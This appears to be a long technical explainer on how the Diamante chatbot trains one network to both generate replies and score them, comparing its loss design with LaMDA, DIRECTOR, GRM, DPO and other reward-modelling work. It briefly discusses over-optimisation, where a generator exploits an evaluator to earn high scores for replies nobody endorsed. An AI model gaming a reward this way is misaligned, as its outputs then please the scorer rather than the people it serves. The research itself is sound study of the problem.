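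$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\tfrac{1}{3}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s(c,r_H) - s(c,r_M)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s(c,r_H) - s(c,r_R)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s(c,r_M) - s(c,r_R)\big)\Big]$$

The generation loss uses only the human reply, while the preference loss averages three comparisons: human reply over candidate, human reply over random reply, and candidate over random reply. Neither term has a coefficient, so their nominal weights are equal.

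Adding an imitation loss to the evaluator's loss has a precedent. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) describes the same combination, with an adjustable weight on the imitation term, and credits *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) with finding that it helps an evaluator transfer to new tasks. There, imitation is used to improve the evaluator. Diamante also uses the generator, so the combined loss has to train it well too.

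### One network with two outputs

PLATO-XL has 72 transformer layers, which turn each token into a list of 3,072 numbers called its hidden state. The usual output layer converts a hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Diamante adds one linear layer that converts a hidden state into the preference score:

$$s(c, r) = w \cdot h(c, r) + b$$

Here $h(c,r)$ is the hidden state at one extra token after the end of the reply, so it can draw on the whole context and reply. *A General Language Assistant* also takes its score from the final token. The new layer has 3,073 parameters in a network of 11 billion, so telling good replies from bad ones depends almost entirely on the shared layers. Because the preference loss uses only differences between scores, $b$ cancels out and training never changes it.

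In training, the same network processes the context three times, once with each reply. That takes up to three times the computation of fine-tuning on the human reply alone. An implementation could avoid some of this computation by reusing the context's hidden states, which in PLATO-XL don't depend on the reply.

### The preference loss in numbers

Suppose the network gives the human reply a score of 1.2, the candidate 0.4 and the random reply −1.0.

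| Comparison | Score difference | Loss | Probability given to the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human over candidate | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| Human over random | 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| Candidate over random | 1.4 | 0.220 | 0.198 |
| Mean | | 0.232 | |

If all three scores were equal, each comparison would have a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, and so would the mean.

The last column also gives the strength of the push that each comparison exerts on its two scores, up for the winner and down for the loser. Adding the pushes and dividing by three gives the total for each reply:

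- The human reply wins twice, so its score goes up with strength $(0.310 + 0.100)/3 = 0.137$.
- The random reply loses twice, so its score goes down with strength $(0.100 + 0.198)/3 = 0.099$.
- The candidate loses once and wins once, so its score goes down with strength $(0.310 - 0.198)/3 = 0.037$.

Training can also raise the candidate's score. If the score were −0.6 instead of 0.4, it would be closer to the random reply's score than to the human reply's, and training would push it up with a strength of 0.086. When all three scores are equal, the two pushes on the candidate's score cancel, and training pushes the other two scores apart with a strength of 0.333 each.

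The network soon learns little from the random reply. Most random replies are off the subject, so their scores drop quickly. Once the random reply in the example reaches −4, its two comparisons have losses of 0.006 and 0.012, and the gradient on its score falls to 0.006. The comparison between the human reply and the candidate still has a loss of 0.371, so from then on the network learns almost entirely from that comparison.

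This makes the mean loss a poor measure of progress. An evaluator that scored every random reply far below the others but always scored the human reply and the candidate equally would have a mean loss of $0.693/3 = 0.231$. The evaluator in the table has a mean loss of 0.232, yet it gives the human reply a 69% chance of beating the candidate.

### What the preference loss does to the generator

The preference loss acts on the scores, and through them on the score layer and the shared layers. It leaves the output layer over tokens alone, unless that layer shares its weights with the layer that reads tokens in, as it does in many language models. But token probabilities depend on the shared layers, so they change as a side effect. After a small update of size $\eta$ on the preference loss alone, the log-probability of a reply changes by approximately

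$$\Delta \log p(r \mid c) \approx -\eta \, \nabla_\theta \log p(r \mid c) \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pref}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The product of the two gradients can have either sign, so the preference loss might make the preferred reply more probable or less probable. The generation loss is the only term that directly raises the human reply's probability, and neither term directly lowers the rejected candidate's.

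Reinforcement learning against a score works differently. Its update follows the gradient of the average score of the generator's own replies:

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\big[s(c,r)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[s(c,r)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(r \mid c)\big]$$

Here the score multiplies the gradient of the reply's log-probability, so it changes that probability directly. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) trains a generator this way, combining the ordinary generation loss with a reward from a ranker. It alternates between updating the generator and updating the ranker.

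*HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also trains the generator directly, by adding a DPO loss on its probabilities to the preference loss on the scores. The DPO loss raises the preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected one's. Diamante uses neither method. It never trains its generator to raise the score, which removes the usual cause of over-optimisation, but as a result the annotators' rejections affect what the user sees mainly when the system reranks candidates.

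Lu and colleagues' experiments don't show whether the preference loss also improved the text. When they removed it, they also had to stop choosing replies by preference score, so the comparison mixes the two effects. The best evidence that such a loss is at least harmless comes from *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022). They gave a 400-million-parameter dialogue model a second output that classified each possible next token as desirable or undesirable, and used those classifications to steer generation. When they trained the shared layers on both tasks, an independent classifier classified 90.3% of replies as safe, against 77.5% when the language model stayed frozen. Word overlap with human replies on ordinary conversations hardly differed, at 0.156 and 0.157.

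#### What the generation loss does for the scores

There is stronger evidence that training on generation helps evaluation than the reverse. A new score layer normally starts with random weights $w$. The gradient for a reply's hidden state is the gradient for its score multiplied by $w$, so the first updates move the shared layers in arbitrary directions and can damage what they learned in pre-training. Yang, Ding and colleagues propose adding a text-generation loss to protect against this, because it requires the hidden states to remain useful for generating text.

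Adding a loss for imitating the preferred reply made evaluators more accurate. For evaluators built on a 2-billion-parameter model and trained with 40,000 preference pairs, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 71.5% on held-out pairs from the same source, and from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with different prompts. Using a DPO loss instead of imitation gave only 71.6% on HHH-Alignment. With 400,000 pairs, the two losses did about equally well (79.8% for imitation, 79.2% for DPO). Freezing the shared layers also prevents damage to them, but it gave the lowest accuracy on nearly every test, so the layers need to adapt.

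Liu and colleagues also found that a loss on the text improved the scores. Their combined loss raised the average accuracy of an evaluator built on instruction-tuned Mistral-7B from 73.2% to 76.5% across five datasets. Diamante's training set has about 84,000 utterances, much closer in size to the smaller of Yang and Ding's two sets, and its generation loss is plain imitation. These results suggest that Diamante's evaluator gains from the generation loss, although none of them involved Chinese chat or an 11-billion-parameter model.

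Sharing layers may bias the evaluator toward its own generator's replies. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the evaluator gave higher scores to replies from the generator that shared its layers than to replies from a separately trained DPO model, even when an ideal evaluator rated the two about equally good. This matters little when every candidate comes from the same generator, but it makes the preference score unsuitable for comparing Diamante with another chatbot.

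### The training recipe

Lu and colleagues fine-tune the pre-trained PLATO-XL for five epochs with a batch size of 168. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rises steadily to a peak of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ over the first 500 steps, then falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. The optimiser is Adam, which adapts the size of each parameter's updates to its recent gradients. Contexts can have up to 384 tokens and replies up to 128. Training ran on eight 40 GB A100 GPUs.

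The training set contains 83,765 utterances, of which 5,838 are openings that had no candidates. If the remaining 77,927 are the training examples, an epoch takes about 464 steps and the whole run about 2,320. The learning rate therefore rises throughout the first epoch, then falls to about $0.9 \times 10^{-6}$ by the end of the run. Raising the rate gradually probably protects the shared layers while the score layer is still close to random. A developer who wanted more protection could train the score layer alone for a few hundred steps before updating anything else.

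Lu and colleagues draw a new candidate and random reply for every epoch, and they redraw any candidate identical to the human reply. Two identical replies always receive the same score, so the upward and downward pushes would cancel and the model would learn nothing from the comparison. Without redrawing, this would happen in about 2.6% of examples, since annotators selected a candidate unchanged for 18% of utterances and that candidate would be drawn one time in seven.

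### Weighting the two terms

Equal coefficients don't give the two losses equal influence. Lu and colleagues write the generation loss as a sum over the tokens of the reply. If a reply has ten tokens and the network gives each a probability of 0.2, the generation loss is 16.1, compared with a preference loss of 0.232 in the example above.

The losses' slopes matter more than their values because the slopes determine the updates, and they show a similar imbalance. For each token, the generation loss pushes up the network's raw output for the correct token with a strength of $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, which adds up to 8 over the ten tokens. The preference loss pushes up the human reply's score with a strength of 0.137, and that strength could never exceed 0.667. The comparison is rough because these pushes pass through different layers before reaching the shared ones.

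Many implementations average the generation loss over tokens instead, which would reduce the 8 to 0.8. The paper doesn't discuss this choice, although it changes the balance by a factor equal to the number of tokens in the reply. Anyone reproducing the method should check the released code for this choice before adjusting anything else.

Because the preference loss is divided by three, once the comparisons involving the random reply contribute little, it is effectively one third of the loss for ranking the human reply above the candidate. A developer who wanted that comparison to have a weight of 1 would have to triple the preference loss.

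#### What other projects chose

The training objective can be written as $L_{\text{gen}} + \lambda L_{\text{pref}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference loss relative to the generation loss. Diamante sets $\lambda$ to 1, and Lu and colleagues report no tests of other values. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) also gives equal weight to its two losses, one for language modeling and one for judging whether a solution is correct. In *Efficient RLHF* (2023), Santacroce and colleagues trained a network with the same two outputs as Diamante's and found that a $\lambda$ of 0.1 generally worked well.

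*Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a full set of results for different loss weights. Its evaluator judges edited images and learns to write the critique that GPT-5 wrote in advance for each edit. The text loss has a weight of $\alpha$ and the preference loss has a weight of $1 - \alpha$. Adam largely cancels changes in the overall scale of the loss, so the ratio between the two weights is what matters.

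| Weight on text, $\alpha$ | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Accuracy on EditReward-Bench | Accuracy on MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | preference loss only | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 83.2% | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 84.3% | 68.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 85.1% | 69.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 84.7% | 70.9% |

Every weight on text that they tried improved the scores. From equal weights upwards, accuracy varied by no more than 2 percentage points on either benchmark. If dialogue behaves similarly, Diamante's choice of 1 is reasonable, and a developer worried about the quality of the text could reduce $\lambda$ considerably without hurting the evaluator. That similarity is far from certain, because a critique explains why an edit is good or bad, whereas a chat reply doesn't explain its own quality. The table also covers only the evaluator's accuracy, not how well the network wrote at each weight.

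The text has to match its example. When Yang, Long and colleagues shuffled the critiques so that each accompanied the wrong images, accuracy fell to 68.3% and 59.2%, well below training with no text. Short neutral captions of the right images helped, but less than critiques. Diamante's human replies meet this requirement because each answers its own context.

#### How often the generator sees each reply

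The balance also depends on how often each human reply appears. *Training Verifiers* samples 100 solutions to each problem and mixes language and verifier data equally, so each original example appears about 100 times as often as it otherwise would. Santacroce and colleagues pair the best answer to each StackExchange question with at most three others, partly to avoid over-training on the best answer.

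Diamante limits repetition by drawing one candidate per context in each epoch, so the generator trains on each human reply only five times. Turning all seven candidates into separate training examples would raise this to 35, and the generator might start to memorise the replies. Calculating the generation loss once per context in each epoch is safer, however many preference pairs the context supplies.

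### Harder negatives

Random replies soon stop being informative, so an obvious improvement to try is replacing them with more plausible wrong replies. If the random reply in the example scored 0 instead of −4, the push on its score would be 0.211 instead of 0.006, about 36 times as strong. Lu and colleagues don't report trying this.

Such replies can come from other conversations on the same topic, which Baidu's topic tagger makes easy to find. In the hairball conversation, a line about which vacuum cleaner picks up cat hair best would be on topic but wouldn't address the owner's worry. An evaluator couldn't reject it for unrelated words alone. Later turns of the same conversation would also work. Earlier turns are worse because they already appear in the context, so the evaluator might learn only to detect repetition.

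A reply taken from a similar conversation may suit the context better than PLATO-XL's candidate, and the preference loss would then train the evaluator to rank the two in the wrong order. A developer could have people check a few hundred examples first, or start with random replies and introduce harder ones in later epochs. Any replacement should also come from human writers, because training the evaluator to rank a model's candidate above human text discourages it from simply favouring human writing.

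Training can also use the displayed candidate that the evaluator currently scores highest, instead of a random one. This makes the candidate harder and focuses training on the evaluator's mistakes, but it tends to select near-duplicates of the human reply and good candidates that the annotator never read.

### Imbalance in the training curves

The generation loss is usually much larger than the preference loss, so a plot of their total hides most changes in the preference loss. A developer should plot the generation loss per token and each of the three comparisons separately, all on held-out conversations.

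If the preference loss has too little influence, the model writes fluent replies but gives them useless scores. The generation loss falls normally, and the losses for the two comparisons with random replies quickly approach zero. The loss for the comparison between the human reply and the candidate stays near 0.693, which means that the evaluator is guessing. The average preference loss still drops from 0.693 to about 0.231 before leveling off, so training can look successful if only the average is plotted. Raising $\lambda$ may help, but noisy choices can produce the same curve. If a higher $\lambda$ lowers the preference loss on the training data but not on held-out data, the annotations are probably at fault.

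When the preference loss has too much influence, the scores are accurate but the text gets worse. The human-over-candidate loss keeps falling while the held-out generation loss reaches a minimum and starts to rise. Training for too many epochs can also make the held-out generation loss rise. A run with the same number of epochs and $\lambda$ set to 0 shows which is the cause. If the generation loss rises in that run too, training should stop earlier. If it doesn't, the preference loss is damaging the shared layers and $\lambda$ should be reduced.

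Some irregularity early in training is normal. Yang, Long and colleagues saw larger gradients at first when they gave the text loss more weight, but the gradients settled within the first epoch. Their preference loss also fell faster and more steadily with the text loss than without it.

A lower generation loss doesn't always mean better text. Santacroce and colleagues compared a jointly trained 1.3-billion-parameter model with one fine-tuned only to generate, using a set of instructions with ranked answers. The joint model had the better perplexity (1.66 against 1.71), a measure that rises and falls with the generation loss per token. Yet GPT-4 preferred the generation-only model's answers 52.2% of the time and the joint model's 36.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two training methods did about equally well. The researchers suspect that the smaller network lacked the capacity for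 both tasks. In Misra and colleagues' email experiment, too, a good fit to held-out text didn't guarantee good output, so people should compare sampled replies from several checkpoints before choosing $\lambda$ or deciding when to stop training.

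## Choosing between one shared network and separate models

Diamante's generator and evaluator share every layer except the last. This saves memory and lets training on each task help the other, but an update that improves the scores can also make the text worse. A developer could instead keep separate models, train one network on the two tasks in turn, or use the generator's own probabilities as the preference score. The table compares the four options for a generator the size of PLATO-XL. It assumes two bytes for each of the 11 billion parameters and a separate evaluator of the same size.

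| Option | Weights in memory | Work needed to score a reply | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 44 GB | The evaluator reads the context and the reply | The evaluator suits the generator poorly |
| One network, trained in sequence | 22 GB | A few extra tokens | Later training erases earlier skills |
| One network, trained jointly | 22 GB | One extra token | The two tasks compete |
| The generator's own probabilities | 22 GB, or 44 GB with a frozen copy of the starting model | The frozen copy reads the context and the reply | The score depends too much on wording |

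Each of the 40 GB processors used to train Diamante could hold one copy of the model's weights but not two. However, a separate evaluator can be much smaller than the generator, which reduces the extra memory needed for two models.

### What sharing saves

Suppose the context has 300 tokens and the generator writes 20 candidates of 20 tokens each. A separate evaluator has to process at least 700 tokens to score them. Diamante's network has already processed those tokens while generating the candidates, so it needs only one more token per candidate, which Lu and colleagues call negligible extra computation. The difference in time is smaller than these counts suggest, because a network can process existing tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones one by one.

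A separate reranker can add little time. Arora and colleagues compared one with DIRECTOR, the dialogue model with a second output that classifies each possible next token. In their safety test, a 400-million-parameter generator alone took 0.228 seconds per example. Adding a 300-million-parameter reranker raised this to 0.247 seconds, while DIRECTOR took 0.316. In a second test, on contradictions, DIRECTOR was slightly faster than the reranker.

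Sharing a network saves much more time when the evaluator guides every token than when it scores finished replies. FUDGE, which uses a separate classifier to rescore the ten most probable tokens at each step, took 1.988 seconds per example in the safety test and 7.347 in the contradiction test. DIRECTOR avoids this delay by scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass. Diamante scores only finished replies, so saving memory is a better reason to share its network than saving time.

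Memory matters most in reinforcement learning, because the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs four models at once: the generator, a frozen copy of it for the drift penalty, the evaluator, and a critic that predicts the eventual reward. Santacroce and colleagues reduced these to one network by using adapters, which are small sets of added weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. Turning off the generator's adapter recovers the frozen copy, and turning off the critic's adapter recovers the evaluator.

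The experiments used Llama 7B on an 80 GB processor. The win rates come from GPT-4's comparisons of all the trained models on four datasets.

| Setup for PPO | Memory for weights | Seconds per sample | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | 53.2 GB | 18.75 | 50.7% |
| One network, separate adapters for generator and critic | 15.9 GB | 6.47 | 55.5% |
| One network, one adapter for both | 14.3 GB | 5.01 | 46.5% |

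Most of the extra speed comes from using the saved memory to process four samples at a time. Sharing the adapter as well saved little more and gave worse results than skipping reinforcement learning (48.5%). The researchers suspect it made PPO, which is already unstable, even less stable. With a smaller 1.3-billion-parameter model, the four-model setup beat the shared network with two adapters, 56.6% to 52.3%. A network therefore seems to need some dedicated capacity for each task, either through its size or through separate adapters.

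A more recent design gives only the evaluator an adapter. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026), the evaluator uses the generator's frozen weights, an adapter and a small scoring layer, and its trainable parameters are about 1% of the network. Training the evaluator this way can't damage the generator's text, because the generator runs without the adapter. But the adapter changes the hidden states, so the network has to process each reply again to score it.

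With separate models, the developer doesn't have to balance two losses, but the evaluator still has to match the generator. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that PPO results dropped significantly when the two came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. When both matched, evaluators with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good generators. A developer who trains a separate evaluator for reinforcement learning should therefore start from the generator's base model before seeking a higher benchmark score.

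### Training in sequence: LaMDA

LaMDA's developers trained one network on evaluation first and generation afterwards. Its largest version has 137 billion parameters.

#### The ratings

Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers hold 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, each lasting 14 to 30 turns. Five other workers then judged every reply on three questions:

- **Sensibleness:** Does the reply make sense in context, without contradicting anything said earlier?
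- **Specificity:** Does it belong to this context? "Me too" is not a specific answer to "I love Eurovision", but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is.
- **Interestingness:** Is it likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or is it unexpected, witty or insightful?

A reply counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of the five workers said it was. A reply that wasn't sensible automatically failed the other two questions, and one that wasn't specific couldn't count as interesting. This prevents the evaluator from learning to reward replies that are surprising but don't make sense.

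Workers held another 8,000 conversations to collect safety data. Some chatted naturally, some raised sensitive topics, and some tried to provoke replies that broke the safety rules. Three people checked each reply against every rule, and a reply counted as safe only if, for each rule, at least two of them found no violation.

#### Scores as extra tokens

LaMDA learns to predict ratings as it would any other token, without a separate score layer. Each training example for the evaluator is a line of text containing the context, the reply, the name of an attribute and a rating of 1 or 0. For the reply "not much" to "What's up?", the line might end with "sensible" and a 1, or with "interesting" and a 0. The loss applies only to the rating.

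To score a new reply, the system appends the attribute's name and reads the probability that the next token is the desired rating. The network has already processed the context and the reply, so scoring each attribute requires processing only a few more tokens. Because the score is a probability, LaMDA can use a fixed safety threshold.

The system ranks the candidates that pass its safety filter by

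$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Suppose a dull reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.1. With triple weight on the first probability, it scores 3.15. A vivid but confused reply with 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 3.0, and a fairly good reply with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 scores highest at 3.8. With equal weights, the confused reply would tie with the good one at 2.2, so the triple weight makes the user less likely to receive a confused reply.

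The fine-tuned network then filtered the conversations used to train it as a generator. Another round of fine-tuning taught it to look up facts with a search system, a calculator and a translator. The finished model's replies were sensible 92.3% of the time and more interesting than the crowdworkers' replies. Thoppilan and colleagues call the crowdworkers' replies a weak baseline, because nobody had trained the workers or paid them extra to be interesting. Fine-tuning on the labels improved safety significantly, while making the model larger barely improved it.

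#### Diamante's reasons for departing from it

Lu and colleagues give three reasons for their different design. First, later training may erase earlier skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. LaMDA's evaluator is most at risk because the network learned that skill first. Second, detailed ratings are expensive and annotators struggle to agree on them. Third, an earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gives evidence that learning from ranked replies works better than learning from yes-or-no labels.

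Only the first objection concerns the order of training. A developer could train a network in sequence on Diamante's preference pairs, which would answer the second and third objections, or train one jointly on LaMDA's ratings. LaMDA's order also has an advantage that Lu and colleagues don't mention, which is that the evaluator is ready in time to filter the generator's training data. Diamante doesn't need this filter because annotators had already approved every reply, but a developer with many unchecked conversations might.

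Lu and colleagues compared Diamante with other Chinese dialogue models and commercial chatbots, but not with LaMDA. Their tests of joint training removed the preference loss instead of moving it to another stage. A fair test would train three versions of PLATO-XL on the same data, one jointly, one with evaluation first and one with generation first. Measuring both skills after every stage would show whether forgetting is a problem here.

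#### A recent comparison of training orders

The closest test since then comes from mathematics. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to solve problems and to judge whether their own solutions were correct. They used reinforcement learning for both tasks, with rewards based on an automatic check against the right answer. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across six benchmarks.

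| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Judging only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating phases | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Mixing both tasks in every step, the method most like Diamante's, did worse on average than either judging first or alternating at all three model sizes. The average differences are small, but scores on individual test sets sometimes varied widely. On one set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.1% when trained only on solving and 9.8% with mixed training.

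Learning to judge helped the models solve problems, but learning to solve problems did not reliably help them judge. Chen and colleagues also had the models judge another model's solutions. Training on solving alone changed judging accuracy by 0.4, −4.6 and 4.4 percentage points, from smallest to largest model, while training on judging raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0.

These results weaken the case against training in sequence, but they don't settle the question for chat. A mathematical solution is right or wrong, and someone who can spot an error may know how to avoid it, but recognising a witty reply may help much less with writing one. Alternating phases would be easy to try with Diamante's data because it needs only a different schedule for the same two losses.

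### Training jointly: what sharing contributes

#### DIRECTOR

DIRECTOR's experiments come closest to isolating the effect of shared training on dialogue. Arora and colleagues alternated between batches of ordinary text for the language model and labelled text for the classifier, so they didn't need both kinds of data for the same contexts. The table gives the results of the safety and contradiction tests.

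| Setup | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 60.7% | 77.0% |
| Separate reranker | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Separate classifier guiding each token (FUDGE) | 62.8% | 88.0% |
| Second output, language model frozen | 77.5% | 91.4% |
| Second output, joint training | 90.3% | 92.1% |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison. Letting the labelled data change the shared layers raised safety by 12.8 percentage points but reduced contradictions by only 0.7 points. The frozen model's layers may already have contained most of the information needed to detect contradictions, but less of that needed to detect toxicity.

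The gap in safety between DIRECTOR and the reranker is larger, at 15.7 points, but harder to interpret. The reranker was a smaller network and could only choose among finished replies, so it had no safe option when every candidate was toxic. DIRECTOR could adjust its reply after any word. Diamante also reranks finished replies, so sharing layers can't be expected to give it DIRECTOR's full advantage.

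Human raters confirmed the improvement over the plain language model, judging 107 of DIRECTOR's 150 replies safe, compared with 54 of the language model's 150. The same pattern held with a 3-billion-parameter model. The language model used in these tests dates from 2020 and tended to answer toxic messages with toxic replies, so a current model would leave less room for improvement.

#### How a generation loss protects the evaluator

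Yang and colleagues call an evaluator trained with an added generation loss a Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). The added loss also helped when they trained evaluators on 400,000 preference pairs instead of 40,000. The table gives the accuracy of evaluators built on a 2-billion-parameter model.

| Evaluator | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
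| Preference loss only | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Three evaluators combined | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| Preference loss and generation loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The generation loss added 1.1 percentage points on held-out pairs from the same source but 6.4 on HHH-Alignment, where the prompts and replies were different. It also matched or beat combining three evaluators on two of the three tests, with much less compute.

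The likely explanation is that preference pairs contain little information about what an evaluator should ignore. Each pair records only which of two replies annotators preferred. If they usually preferred longer replies, an evaluator can fit the training data by tracking length and discarding much of what the network had learned about tone, facts and subject matter. This does little harm on similar data, but it causes errors on new prompts where length no longer predicts the preferred reply. Predicting the next word requires the discarded information, so a generation loss keeps it in the shared layers.

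Yang and colleagues also derive the method from a contest between an evaluator and a generator that tries to exploit it:

$$\min_\theta \Big\{ L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi \big( \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi}[s_\theta(c,r)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) \big) \Big\}$$

The first term fits the evaluator to the annotators' choices. The second grows when some generator $\pi$ can get high scores without drifting far from the starting model, as measured by KL, so it penalizes an evaluator that gives high scores to replies nobody endorsed. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the weight on this risk of exploitation. Under certain assumptions, solving for the worst-case generator turns the expression into the preference loss plus two losses on text, one of which trains the model to imitate the preferred reply. GRM drops the exact link between the score and the generator, so the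 derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

GRM's evaluators were harder to exploit than ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues trained both kinds on 20,000 pairs labelled by a stronger evaluator, then used them to choose among up to 405 replies. With 7-billion-parameter evaluators, the stronger evaluator gave GRM's choices an average score of 1.5 and the ordinary evaluator's choices 0.5. GRM kept its advantage when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Adding the generation loss to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model raised its RewardBench score from 84.7 to 87.0. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that the evaluator still gets only one label for a whole reply and has to work out which part earned it.

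These findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, whose models didn't reliably learn to judge solutions by practicing solving problems. In GRM, the model learns to judge from the preference pairs, and the generation loss preserves knowledge it uses for judging.

GRM's results support adding a generation loss to an evaluator, but not necessarily using the same network to write the replies. Its tests measure only the scores, and a separate network wrote the candidates. A developer could get the same benefit by training an evaluator this way and keeping the generator separate.

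### Learning together in two networks

A generator and an evaluator can be trained together with separate weights. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) update two networks in turn. They aim for the evaluator to learn from demonstrations (here, replies written by people) as well as preference pairs.

Each round has two steps. Reinforcement learning first improves the generator against the current scores. The evaluator then takes a step in the direction

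$$w\big[\nabla s(c,r_H) - \nabla s(c,r_G)\big] + \big[1 - \sigma(s(c',r^+) - s(c',r^-))\big]\big[\nabla s(c',r^+) - \nabla s(c',r^-)\big]$$

The first part raises the score of a human demonstration $r_H$ and lowers the score of the generator's current reply $r_G$. The weight of this part is $w$. The second part is the ordinary update for a preference pair. Diamante also ranks human replies above candidates from a model, but PLATO-XL generated those candidates before training began. Li and colleagues use replies from the current generator, so the comparison changes as the generator improves.

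#### Why the standard sequence can waste data

Their argument against separate stages is easiest to see with two possible replies, A and B. Suppose people wrote A in 800 of 1,000 demonstrations, but A won only 3 of 10 direct comparisons. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, the standard sequence adds the reward learned from each source, which multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{800}{200} \times \frac{3}{7} \approx 1.71$$

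The generator then writes A about 63% of the time, because ten noisy comparisons count as much as a thousand demonstrations. Joint learning pools the counts, giving $(800+3)/(1000+10)$, or about 80%. Pooling also limits the influence of a few bad demonstrations when there are many comparisons.

Pooling treats a demonstration and a comparison as equally informative. They may not be, since a comparison tests two replies directly, while a demonstration may only be the first reply the annotator thought of. A developer can adjust for this with the weight $w$. The problem is also milder in Diamante, where each turn supplies both kinds of data and neither can greatly outnumber the other.

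In experiments with generators of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Li and colleagues' method scored higher than the standard sequence on helpfulness and harmlessness, according to an outside evaluator. It also did better across six benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, using 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 preference pairs. Its reward model was more accurate on RewardBench than one trained on preferences alone. These gains support learning from demonstrations and preferences at once, but they don't show whether sharing layers helps. The drawback is that the method requires repeated reinforcement learning, which Diamante avoids.

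### Using the generator's own probabilities as the score

#### How direct preference optimisation works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, removes the separate score. It starts from the objective of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. For any score $s$, the generator that best balances a high score against staying close to the starting model is

$$p^*(r \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\text{start}}(r \mid c)\, e^{s(c,r)/\beta}$$

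where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives the score in terms of the generator:

$$s(c,r) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(r \mid c)}{p_{\text{start}}(r \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

$Z(c)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible reply. But it depends only on the context, so it cancels out when the preference loss subtracts one score from another. What remains is a loss that trains the generator directly:

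$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(r^+ \mid c)}{p_{\text{start}}(r^+ \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p(r^- \mid c)}{p_{\text{start}}(r^- \mid c)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Training has raised the preferred reply's log-probability from −20 to −18, so its score is 0.2. The rejected reply's log-probability has fallen from −19 to −22, so its score is −0.3. The difference of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted 62% chance that people prefer the first reply, and the loss is 0.47.

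This score measures how much training has made the reply more or less likely. It differs from the generation probability, which ranked the candidates poorly in Lu and colleagues' data. A dull reply such as "me too" may be very probable, but it was already probable in the starting model, so the division removes that advantage.

#### Why these scores are often worse

Researchers call this an implicit reward model, and they call a model with its own score layer an explicit reward model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types from the same language models, using the same data and preference loss. The explicit models usually ranked new replies in the training domain more accurately than the implicit ones did.

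Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognise good replies without learning to write them. This rules out the obvious explanation that it has to learn the harder task of writing them first. To rank a correct answer above an incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, the model needs to make correct answers more probable by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta/\beta$ is 2, a correct answer with a probability of one in a billion needs to rise to only about seven in a billion, so the model would still almost never write it.

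They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it wrote no valid routes itself.

The better explanation concerns wording. If an explicit model's shared layers stay fixed, a training step on one pair changes the score of another reply $r'$ in proportion to

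$$h(c',r') \cdot \big(h(c,r^+) - h(c,r^-)\big)$$

The hidden states $h$ tend to represent meaning, so raising the preferred reply's score usually raises a paraphrase's score too. An implicit model's scores depend on the particular words. Raising the probability of "Yes" at the start of a reply lowers the probability of other words in that position, possibly including "Absolutely", so a reply with the same meaning can get a lower score.

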